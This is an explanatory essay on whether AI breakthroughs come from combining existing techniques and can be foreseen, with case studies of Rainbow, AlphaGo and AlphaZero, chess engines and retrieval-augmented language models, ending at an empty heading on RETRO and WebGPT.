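# How often AI breakthroughs come from combining existing techniques, and whether they can be foreseen

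## What counts as a combination, and what a base rate would measure

Many advances in artificial intelligence (AI) consist largely of existing techniques. In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the company DeepMind combined two methods, both more than twenty years old, in a program called DQN. The first, Q-learning, is a form of trial-and-error learning in which a program estimates how many points each possible action will eventually bring in each situation. Plain Q-learning needs a separate entry for every situation, and a video game has far too many. The second, a convolutional neural network, finds patterns in images but does not choose actions by itself. DQN used the network to estimate Q-learning's values from the pixels on the screen. With a store of past play to learn from, it reached human level on many Atari games, as Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) recount in *Rainbow*.

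How often large AI gains come from combining existing techniques matters for predicting what AI systems will do next, including dangerous things. If the parts of the next system are already published, someone might foresee it. But the claim that "AI breakthroughs usually come from combining things" is too vague to check without first deciding what to count.

### Terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training means giving it examples and adjusting those numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, and models generally get better as developers use more of it. A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of writing to predict the next piece of text, and as a result it can answer questions or write programs. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical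 reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward, without being told which action was best. Q-learning is one example. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much it contributed.

A component technique is a method that researchers had published and shown to work before the system that uses it appeared. A combination is a system whose main new step is joining component techniques. A capability jump is a gain on some task well above the earlier trend.

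AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances across the history of technology, offers one way to quantify "well above" by counting how many years early an advance arrives. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new device that reaches 800 makes 100 years of progress in five, so it arrives 95 years early. AI Impacts calls anything more than ten years early a substantial discontinuity.

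The answer depends heavily on which trend one extends and which quantity one measures. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, but showed no clear advance in energy per dollar. By the same method, neither computer chess between 1984 and 2018 nor AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, shows a jump of more than ten years, though the trend before AlexNet was only two years long. Ten years is a very high bar in AI, where few benchmarks last that long, so it is better to use a looser test of whether a result was far from what people would have predicted by extending the trend.

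Benchmarks add a trap of their own. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score = σ(a(m − d)),

where m is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty, a the steepness of the benchmark, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. They estimate that the best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Take a benchmark with a steepness of 4. Perfectly steady progress at that pace would move its score from roughly 1% to 10%, then 50%, then 90% in successive years. Anyone watching that benchmark alone would report a leap from 10% to 50%, although nothing unusual had happened. A jump that shows up on several unrelated benchmarks at once is much better evidence.

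### When the joining explains the gain

If a combination is any system made of older parts, nearly everything counts as one. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), an economics paper on AI in research, follows the economist Martin Weitzman in treating recombination of existing knowledge as the main source of new ideas. *CHIMERA* (2025) is a database of recombinations extracted automatically from scientists' own descriptions in published papers. If every entry in such a database counted, the question of how often breakthroughs come from combination would be trivial. A breakthrough should count as a combination only if its gain comes from joining the parts, rather than from a new part, more compute or more data.

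*Rainbow* is close to a clear example of a combination. By 2017 researchers had published many separate improvements to DQN, and Hessel and colleagues combined six of them in one program. One, prioritised replay, makes the program revisit past moves more often when it has more to learn from them. Another, distributional learning, makes it predict the whole range of possible future scores instead of the average. They scored each program on 57 Atari games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert. The median score was 79% for DQN, 164% for the best program with a single improvement, and 223% for the combination. Each of their own programs ran on a single graphics processor, and the running times of the variants differed by less than 20%, so extra hardware does not explain the result.

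The ablations are harder to interpret. Removing either prioritised replay or a method that learns from several moves at a time caused a large drop in the median score. Removing double Q-learning, a correction for over-optimistic estimates, changed it little. Yet when that correction was the only addition to DQN, the median had risen from 79% to 117%. Hessel and colleagues suspect that another feature of the combined program already held the estimates down. An ablation therefore measures what a part adds when all the others are present, and a part can look useless merely because another part has the same effect.

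For the same reason, gains from separate techniques rarely multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training compute various improvements to language models save, starting from an older network design, the LSTM. Multiplying the individual savings predicts a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together saved a factor of 7.9. Requiring a combination to exceed the product of its parts' gains would therefore be too strict. A fairer requirement is that it beat the best single part on equal compute and data, which *Rainbow* does.

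Even there, some judgement is needed. Hessel and colleagues had to rework some parts to make them fit together, such as the error measure that decides which memories to replay. They also used a different training optimiser from DQN's and tuned some settings by hand. The reworking seems best treated as part of the combination, since it has little purpose outside it. The optimiser and the tuning could instead explain some of the gain, though probably only a small share.

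In larger systems, other causes of improvement, such as extra computation or better data, can have a bigger effect than combining techniques. A program that lets a language model attempt a problem a hundred times also lets it use a hundred times the computation while answering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that scores depend on how much computation a model gets at this stage and on how the test allocates it. A fair comparison would give the model the same amount of computation without the program. Better data is harder to rule out because companies seldom disclose what they trained on. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

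### Two rates that sound alike

A base rate is how often something has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. The claim that breakthroughs come from combinations can refer to two different base rates.

The combination share is the fraction of past capability jumps that are explained by combining existing techniques. Its denominator is every jump in the reference class, such as all jumps on major benchmarks in a given decade. The success rate is the fraction of attempted combinations that produced a jump. Its denominator is every serious attempt to combine techniques, including those that people quietly dropped. The two fractions have the same numerator if each successful attempt counts as one jump.

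Imagine a decade with ten jumps, seven of them combinations, and 1,000 attempts to combine things. The combination share is 70%. The success rate is 0.7%. In general

success rate = combination share × (number of jumps ÷ number of attempts),

so the share alone says almost nothing about the success rate. It does not even show that combining is a good way to get a breakthrough. If nine research projects in ten consist of joining older methods, then seven jumps in ten is less than one would expect if the approach made no difference.

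The combination share is useful to someone wondering where the next jump will come from. Someone who has noticed that two published methods would fit together, and worries about the result, needs the success rate instead, as does a developer deciding how large a safety buffer to leave for techniques that nobody has yet tried on its model.

The combination share is the easier of the two to estimate, but it requires a list of jumps compiled without regard to how they came about. A list of famous combinations would give a share of 100% by construction. AI Impacts faced a similar problem when it found substantial discontinuities in 20 of 38 technological trends. It had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them, so it offers its figures only as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are.

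Calculating a success rate requires a count of failures, and most failures are never published. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects evidence of this from several fields. In one study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. In psychology, positive results made up 96% of a sample of ordinary papers but 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. None of this directly measures failed combinations in AI. The closest evidence is in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024), which reviews 82 articles on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. In 93% of the articles, researchers reported beating the standard numerical methods, but in 79% of those cases they had compared their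 method with a weak version of the standard ones.

Machine learning has outlets for disappointing results. *Position* (2024), which urges the field to publish more of them, mentions a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" and a specialist journal with little recent activity. These outlets are far too small to supply a denominator. In the imaginary decade above, if researchers published all seven successes and only 43 of the 993 failures, a careful reader would calculate a success rate of 14%, twenty times the true rate.

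Unpublished failures make the success rate hard to estimate, and so does deciding what counts as an attempt or a success. A week of tinkering by one student may or may not count as an attempt. A combination that failed on a small model and worked on a larger one three years later could count as a failure, a success or both. The success rate depends on these choices, so any estimate should come with a statement of them.

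### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing jumps also calls for a common unit, since ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a trivia quiz may be very different achievements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert both into training compute. They had in mind post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as giving it a web browser. Their procedure has four steps, here with made-up scores:

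1. Train a model with compute C, as efficiently as possible, and record its score without the technique: say 40%.
2. Record the score of a model trained with the same compute C and the technique added: say 55%.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach 55%. Suppose it is five times C.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, which is 5.

Training a series of large models to find C′ is expensive, so Davidson and colleagues used other people's published results and often could only find a lower bound on the gain. For example, if a small model with the technique beats a plain model trained with five times the compute, the gain is more than 5.

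The main limit is that the number applies to only one benchmark. A calculator might improve a model's arithmetic as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, without improving its translations. The extra compute would probably have improved both. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that training language models to reason step by step brought a gain of around 10 on several mathematics and science benchmarks, but essentially no improvement on roughly a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked.

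A huge gain can also mean that extra compute barely raises scores on that particular test. If the plain model's score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a technique adds Δ points, the gain is 10^(Δ/s). The same ten-point improvement is therefore a gain of 10 when s is ten and 100,000 when s is two.

The gain also depends on model size. Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found a gain of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one, so a figure from small models may not carry over to large ones. The ratio also leaves out the cost of running the model, which Davidson and colleagues therefore list separately.

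Sometimes no C′ exists. A language model that has no tools for running code or browsing the web will not gain them through more training, so the ratio is meaningless for many scaffolds, the programs around a model that feed it information and carry out its actions. The ratio still has meaning for some scaffolds. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether models without scaffolds could be trained to reproduce what a model with one could do. Models of the same size fell short, but larger models and models that wrote out longer reasoning could narrow the gap and sometimes close it.

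### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to any candidate, from a chess program to a tool for finding software flaws: which parts existed and since when, what combining them added, what else changed at the same time, and who foresaw the system or built it in parallel.

Dates come first because they determine the lag, the time between the last needed component becoming available and the combination that worked. The oldest component of *Rainbow* dates from 1988 and the two newest from 2017, the same year as the combination, so the lag was under a year. Where available, ablations and compute-equivalent gains help show what combining the components added. Asking what else changed helps avoid crediting the combination with gains that came from more computing power.

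Foresight is the hardest to judge because successful combinations look obvious afterwards. Earlier programs had already joined two or three of *Rainbow*'s six parts, but several *Rainbow* researchers had helped build them, so those programs are weak evidence that outsiders saw the full combination coming. Multiple discovery, in which several groups independently make the same invention at about the same time, is better evidence that a combination could have been found at the time. But we would need a prediction dated before the result to show that anyone knew how well it would work.

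## Go and chess: tree search with a learned evaluation

In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won all five games of a formal match against Fan Hui, the European Go champion. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a head start. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo combined a search through possible sequences of moves with neural networks that had learned to propose moves and judge positions.

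AlphaGo's main components were between three and about twenty years old. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that trained a small neural network by playing against itself. It used temporal-difference learning, which moves the network's estimate for one position towards its estimate for the next, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. AlphaGo also relied on self-play, but it learned to judge positions by a simpler method than temporal differences. Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006. Deep convolutional networks had existed in some form for decades, but they became clearly better than the alternatives in 2012, with AlexNet.

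### Monte Carlo tree search

A classical chess program lists its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line with a formula that mostly adds up the value of the pieces. Both steps are much harder in Go. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, and the game lasts longer. Go stones are all alike, and a single stone can decide whether a large group survives, so nobody had found a good formula.

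Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, an article by developers of the Go program Fuego, concluded that it was best to skip evaluation altogether. A program can instead play random games to the end from a given position and count the wins. If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time, and after move B only 54%, A is probably better. Monte Carlo tree search builds on this by repeating four steps:

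1. Start from the current position and follow moves down the tree of positions examined so far, until reaching its edge.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends. This is a rollout.
3. Add the win or loss to the running totals of every position along the path, and discard the rest of the random game.
4. Add a new position to the tree.

The first step needs a rule for choosing which move to follow. In the standard version, which Jin and Keutzer (2015), in *Convolutional Monte Carlo Rollouts in Go*, set out, the program picks the move with the highest value of

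w/n + c·√(log N / n),

where n is how often it has tried the move, w is how many of those trials ended in a win, N is the number of trials of all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves it has hardly tried, which might be better than they look. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins rather than the best percentage, because seven wins out of ten may be luck and 65,000 out of 100,000 is not.

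With unlimited time, this procedure converges on perfect play. In practice, its strength depends on which moves it tries most and how informative the rollouts are. By 2014 the best programs played like very strong amateurs. One of them, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional when given a four-stone head start.

### Where the networks enter

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of network. A policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained one to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 28 million positions from KGS, an internet Go server. It then improved a copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves from won games more likely and its moves from lost games less likely. A value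 network takes a position and estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. DeepMind trained it on games that the improved policy network had played against itself.

The policy network enters at the first step of the search. AlphaGo follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√ΣN / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q(s,a) is the average result of the trials that went through move a in position s, P(s,a) is the probability the policy network gives that move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and ΣN is the total for all moves in that position. DeepMind set c to 5. When the search reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate v with the result z of one quick rollout.

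Suppose a position has only two moves, A and B. The policy network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. The search has tried A 29 times with an average result of 0.1, and B 7 times with an average of 0.3. That makes 36 trials in total, and the square root of 36 is 6.

- A scores 0.1 + 5 × 0.8 × 6/30 = 0.90.
- B scores 0.3 + 5 × 0.2 × 6/8 = 1.05.

The search therefore follows B, although the policy network gave it a low probability. Suppose the value network rates the new position as even (v = 0) but the rollout ends in a loss (z = −1). Their average, −0.5, lowers B's average result from 0.3 to 0.2. B's bonus also shrinks, because the search has tried it once more. On the next pass B scores about 0.88 and A about 0.91, so the search goes back to A.

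When there are 250 legal moves instead of two, the policy network gives most of them a probability near zero, so the search rarely explores them. The value network reduces the need to follow each line to the end of the game. Silver and colleagues found that a single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging many rollouts played by their improved policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

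### Earlier and parallel versions

Go programs combined learned evaluation with search long before AlphaGo. In 1996 a program called NeuroGo added a small neural network to a classical search and played at a weak amateur's level on the full board. In 2007 programmers added learned move prediction and learned evaluation to Monte Carlo tree search. Both were simple weighted sums of features of the position, and they helped, but not enough to challenge professionals. If NeuroGo counts as an attempt at AlphaGo's combination, the combination took almost twenty years to work.

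In December 2014 two groups independently tried much deeper networks. In Edinburgh, Clark and Storkey trained an eight-layer network that predicted 44% of expert moves, up from a previous best of about 41% (*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, 2014). Earlier move predictors had played poorly, but this one consistently beat GNU Go, a well-known classical Go program.

Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) used a deeper network, with twelve layers, in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It predicted 55% of expert moves and beat GNU Go in 97% of games without any search. Size made most of the difference, as a small three-layer network won only 3% of its games against GNU Go. When the researchers added Monte Carlo tree search to the larger network, it beat the network alone in 87% of games. Several of them, including David Silver and Aja Huang,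 went on to build AlphaGo. Its central combination of a neural network and tree search was already in print ten months before the match with Fan Hui.

Tian and Zhu were working on the same idea at Facebook. Their paper, *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), describes a network called darkforest that was trained to predict the next three moves instead of one. Without search, a later version ranked 3 dan on KGS, where higher amateur dan grades mean stronger play. With tree search it reached 5 dan, about level with the best programs other than AlphaGo, and came third in an online tournament in January 2016. Tian and Zhu say it failed to win because of a bug in its time management. At Berkeley, Jin and Keutzer also put small networks into the rollouts, in December 2015. The developers of Zen, a leading commercial program, were adding neural networks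 to an experimental version around the same time.

This is a clear case of multiple discovery, since at least four groups combined deep networks with tree search within about fourteen months. The first working version came two years after AlexNet, and AlphaGo came three years after it.

Some of that lag was due to engineering. Maddison and colleagues could run about 47,000 rollouts a second, but their network took 0.15 seconds to process a batch of 128 positions. They let the search continue without waiting for the network and added its output when it arrived. Tian and Zhu made the search wait, which gave fewer rollouts but meant that every one used the network's output. Neither team had a network to evaluate positions, nor did Jin and Keutzer; among the published programs, only AlphaGo had one.

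### What each part added

Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo and played the resulting versions against each other and against earlier programs, on a single machine with five seconds per move. They report the results as Elo ratings. A 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games and corresponds to roughly one amateur dan.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Full AlphaGo, one machine | 2890 |
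| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without rollouts | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
| Tree search and rollouts, neither network | 1457 |
| Crazy Stone, the best earlier program tested | 1929 |

The policy network alone is rated 1517 and the tree search with rollouts 1457, both well below Crazy Stone. Together they reach 2416, about 900 points above the better of the two and nearly 500 above Crazy Stone. This is very direct evidence that combining them helped. Adding the value network raises the rating by another 474 points.

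Whether AlphaGo counts purely as a combination depends on how one classes the value network. Networks that evaluate Go positions date back to 1994, but they were weak. DeepMind first tried the obvious way of training a deep one, on complete human games, but the network memorised the results because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it was trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and used a single position from each, which made the two errors almost equal, at about 0.23. This seems to be a substantial new method. Even without the value network, the program that combined the other parts was much stronger than Crazy Stone.

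Someone who knew how good each part of AlphaGo was in isolation could have badly misjudged how well the parts would work together. The policy network that DeepMind had improved by self-play beat the original in more than 80% of games, yet it made the search worse. Silver and colleagues suspect that human players spread their choices over several promising moves, while the improved network concentrated on one. More accurate networks could also hurt by being slow. One variant averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. It won 69% of games against the standard policy network when both played without search, but only 5% when both played inside AlphaGo's search, because each prediction took more than ten times as long. Jin and Keutzer were similarly surprised that using a more accurate network for rollouts produced a weaker program.

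### How much of it was hardware

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written the day before AlphaGo played the top player Lee Sedol, Brundage (2016) argues that AlphaGo's improvement over earlier Go programs looked larger than it was. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program had used. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while most rival programs had one or two developers. With a single graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen.

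The ratings behind this argument are real, but they support a narrower conclusion. With one graphics processor AlphaGo rated 2181, which is 252 points above Crazy Stone. That means winning about four games in five, and AlphaGo had two seconds per move in that test where Crazy Stone had five. With two graphics processors it rated 2738, a lead of more than 800 points. The steep rise from one to two suggests that a single chip was too slow to serve both networks, so the one-processor version is probably a poor guide to the method. Beyond that, returns fell quickly:

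| Graphics processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2181 |
| 2 | 2738 |
| 4 | 2850 |
| 8 | 2890 |
| 176 | 3140 |
| 280 | 3168 |

Increasing AlphaGo's graphics processors from 2 to 280 and its CPUs fortyfold raised its Elo rating by 430 points. It already had most of its lead over earlier programs when running on a machine that a university group could have bought.

Other programs had access to large machines too. At a major tournament in Tokyo in 2014, entrants could use any computer, and some used 2,048 processor cores. Yet Crazy Stone and Zen reached the final on commercially available 64-core hardware. In January 2016, Darkforest used 64 graphics processors, eight times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo, but played only about as well as the older programs.

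The larger system's extra hardware probably did turn a close contest with Fan Hui into a 5–0 win. Silver and colleagues rated him at 2908 on their scale, so he would have been roughly an even match for the single-machine version. He also won two of five faster, informal games. Training needed powerful hardware too. The policy network alone took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors, and Brundage is surely right that the same method would have been hopeless ten or twenty years earlier.

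Brundage's point about the team is stronger. AlphaGo without its value network and Facebook's darkforest with tree search had much the same design, with a deep policy network guiding a Monte Carlo search. That version of AlphaGo rated nearly 500 points above Crazy Stone in DeepMind's own tests, while darkforest was roughly level with Crazy Stone on KGS. The two measurements are not directly comparable, but a gap that wide suggests that much of the gain came from careful engineering by people who knew the field. Data is a less likely explanation, because Tian and Zhu had a public collection of about 170,000 KGS games, similar in size to DeepMind's.

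Brundage's essay understates the importance of the combination when it says that AlphaGo beat all existing programs even without Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network without search was rated 1517, below Crazy Stone at 1929. A version without rollouts did beat every earlier program, but it still used tree search.

### What people forecast

Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had expected it to take at least another decade for a program to beat a professional. The best-known basis for this is a remark by Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone and was an inventor of Monte Carlo tree search. In the spring of 2014, about eighteen months before the first such win, Coulom said that winning without a head start might take ten years, but added that he did not like to make predictions.

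Brundage collected several forecasts that did better. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, in 2015. Early in 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, after a win over the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Yamashita's forecast was one or two years early, and Bowling's was right.

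Yamashita's forecast, an extrapolation that named a date in advance, is stronger evidence than Bowling's. Bowling's is known only from Brundage's recollection, published after the Fan Hui match, and it gave an upper limit of five years, which is easier to satisfy than a date. Bowling also spoke a month after the two papers of December 2014, while Coulom spoke nine months before them, which may explain some of their disagreement.

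None of the three forecasts named the method. In 2007, Deep Blue's chief engineer predicted that a machine could reach world-champion level at Go within ten years, which was almost exactly right, but expected it to do so through the brute-force search that had worked in chess and thought Monte Carlo methods would play no significant part. Clark and Storkey came closest on method. They suggested in 2014 that pattern recognition might be the missing element, with a program using it to discard most moves and looking ahead only at the rest, but they gave no date. Five months earlier, Schaeffer and colleagues had still recommended doing without evaluation.

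Even after the Fan Hui match, people disagreed about whether AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol. Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland, both veteran game programmers, told Scientific American that they expected Lee to win. Brundage drew a line through AlphaGo's ratings at different hardware levels, extended it to the longer thinking time of the coming match, and concluded that hardware alone might bring the program to Lee's level. Because DeepMind was also improving the software, Brundage gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

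Whether AlphaGo was a capability jump depends on which trend it is compared with. It came slightly later than Yamashita's extrapolation of the trend up to 2011 implied, but earlier than the slower progress of the next few years suggested, perhaps by "a few years" in Brundage's estimate.

*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) takes the opposite view, and emphasises that Go programs went from never threatening a professional to being far beyond all of them in about two years. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for years that AI might advance abruptly, but he admits that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against so fast a gain. A reader who later quoted him suggested a possible explanation, which is that making Go programs was not a competitive industry, and competitive industries should see smaller jumps because someone will already have taken each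 intermediate step. This explanation fits the facts reasonably well, since the whole world market for Go programs was worth about a million dollars a year before DeepMind arrived.

### Removing the human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, was simpler and stronger than earlier versions of AlphaGo. It replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network, and it used no rollouts or human games. Within three days of training, it surpassed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and it later won 100 games out of 100 against that version.

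In AlphaGo Zero, searching with the network produced a better choice of move than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict who would win, then searched again with the improved network and repeated this cycle. The search therefore also produced the network's training data, whereas AlphaGo's search had used a network that was already trained.

More than one group thought of this step, too. In May 2017 Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber at University College London published the same basic loop under the name Expert Iteration and tested it on Hex, another board game. A year or more earlier, in a revision of their darkforest paper, Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu had proposed as future work adjusting the network whenever the search ended on a different move from the one the network rated highest. This is one of the few cases in this history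 where someone described the next combination in print before anyone had shown that it worked.

Yudkowsky suggested that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise. Others soon built similar programs. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* recounts that Facebook used the same approach to train a program called ELF for two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors. Running on just one, ELF beat top Korean professionals 14–0. Tencent's Phoenix Go won a computer tournament in April 2018, six months after DeepMind's publication. Superhuman play no longer required much hardware, though training still did. These programs also sometimes lost by misreading a ladder, a long forced chase across the board that human beginners learn to follow.

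### Why chess looks different

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) generalised AlphaGo Zero into AlphaZero, which used one algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play. In chess it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest classical programs, whose evaluation formula people had refined over many years.

Chess programmers then borrowed only part of the idea. In 2020 Stockfish's developers kept their classical search but added a small neural network to evaluate positions, a technique shogi programmers had introduced two years earlier. A classical search checks millions of positions a second, and a network like AlphaZero's would have made it far slower. The small network runs on an ordinary processor, and because a move changes only a few squares, the program can update most of its calculation instead of starting again. Stockfish became considerably stronger. As in AlphaGo,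 the learned evaluation had to fit the speed of the search, but Stockfish's developers achieved this by using a smaller network.

The chess trend from 1984 to 2018 contains no ten-year jump. It comes from a Swedish association that plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The largest departure from the trend, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, was an advance of about four years in 2008. Rybka 3, a much stronger program, joined the list that year at the same time as faster computers, and both seem to have contributed. Deep Blue's 1997 victory over world champion Garry Kasparov made headlines because it passed a human milestone, but the rating list shows no jump around that time.

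The comparison has gaps. The series ends before Stockfish adopted a neural network, and it omits AlphaZero because that program ran on special hardware and was never sold to the public. Go has no equally clean record on fixed hardware. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that chess programs already had a decent evaluation before a learned one replaced it, while Go programs lacked one. Maddison and colleagues reported in 2014 that programmers widely regarded a lack of Go knowledge as the main bottleneck, but that many of them thought a program could not learn a good evaluation. If that explanation is right, a combination produces the largest jump when one component supplies something that earlier systems had to do without, and people in the field may know what is missing years before they know how to supply it.

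## Language models with retrieval: looking things up while answering

Like Go programs before AlphaGo, early language models had an obvious gap in their knowledge. They answered factual questions from their parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so they often got rare facts wrong and had no information about later events. In 2020, teams at Google and Facebook connected language models to a search system that fetches relevant passages for the model to read before it answers. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

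### How retrieval works

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system works as follows:

1. Split a collection of documents into short passages. Wikipedia gave 21 million passages of 100 words each.
2. Use a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers.
3. Use a second network to turn the question into a vector of the same length. Training makes this vector similar to those of passages that help answer the question.
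4. Score each passage by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Fetch the passages with the highest scores, usually five or ten.
5. Have the language model read the question with each passage in turn, and combine the results.

The last step uses the formula

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x)·p(y|x,z),

where x is the question, y a possible answer and z a passage. The first factor, p(z|x), is the weight the system gives the passage. The second is the probability that the model gives answer y after reading it. The weights come from the scores: if f(x,z) is the score of passage z, its weight is e^f(x,z) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the fetched passages.

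Suppose the question is which currency people use in Scotland, and its vector is just (2, 1). Passage A, about banknotes, has the vector (1.5, 1) and scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. Passage B, about Scottish tourism, has the vector (1, 0.6) and scores 2.6. These scores give the passages weights of about 0.8 and 0.2. If the model answers "pound sterling" with probability 0.9 after reading A and 0.3 after reading B, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

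The same formula can train the search. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, show that training on a correct answer pushes each passage's score up or down in proportion to

[p(y|x,z) / p(y|x) − 1]·p(z|x).

For passage A this is (0.9/0.78 − 1) × 0.8, or about +0.12, and for passage B about −0.12. A's score rises because A made the correct answer more likely than average, so nobody has to label A as the right passage.

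In one example from the REALM paper, the model had to fill in the missing word in a sentence explaining that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct because 3 is a "Fermat" prime. BERT, a language model without retrieval, gave "Fermat" a probability of about one in a hundred trillion. REALM retrieved a passage about another Fermat prime, 257, and gave the word a probability of 0.129 across its top eight passages.

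### From word matching to RAG

Since the 1970s, programs have ranked documents by the words they share with a query. BM25, a ranking formula still in wide use, dates from the 1990s. By 2002 a Microsoft program called AskMSR was extracting answers from web search results. Vectors that represent the meaning of words became popular in 2013, and BERT, which made much better vectors for whole passages, appeared in 2018.

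*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) describes DrQA, a system that used word matching to pick Wikipedia articles and a neural network to mark the words in them that answered the question. In 2019 a Google system called ORQA replaced the word matching with vectors from BERT. REALM followed in February 2020, a vector search system called DPR in April, and RAG in May. The standard test for comparing such systems is Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with short answers, scored by the percentage of a system's answers that exactly match a reference answer.

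| System | Looks things up? | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | No | 34.5 |
| ORQA | Yes | 33.3 |
| REALM | Yes | 40.4 |
| DPR, with a network that copies out answers | Yes | 41.5 |
| RAG | Yes | 44.5 |

RAG beat T5 by ten points, although T5 had about 28 times as many parameters as the language model inside RAG. RAG is also almost purely a combination of existing techniques. It joined DPR to BART, a language model from 2019, using an existing program for fast vector search. DPR was the newest of these parts, and RAG followed it by about a month. When Lewis and colleagues used DPR's search without training it further, RAG still scored 41.2 on a development set, compared with 44.0 with further training.

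Most of the ten points, though, came from retrieval in general, because DPR with a simple answer-copying network already scored 41.5. RAG added the ability to write answers instead of copying them, which let it correctly answer 11.8% of the questions for which no fetched passage contained the answer.

Retrieval also had to work well to be worth adding. With BM25 instead of vector search, RAG scored only 31.8 on the development set. ORQA, which used vectors, scored slightly below T5. REALM's training depended on regularly recomputing the passage vectors as the network changed, and when Guu and colleagues did this thirty times less often, the score fell from 38.2 to 28.7. Someone who tried the combination with slightly worse parts could reasonably have concluded that it was no better than a bigger model.

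Retrieval also makes it possible to update a system without retraining it. Lewis and colleagues asked RAG who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It named about 70% of the leaders correctly when it used Wikipedia from the matching year, but at most 12% when it used Wikipedia from the wrong year.

### RETRO and WebGPT

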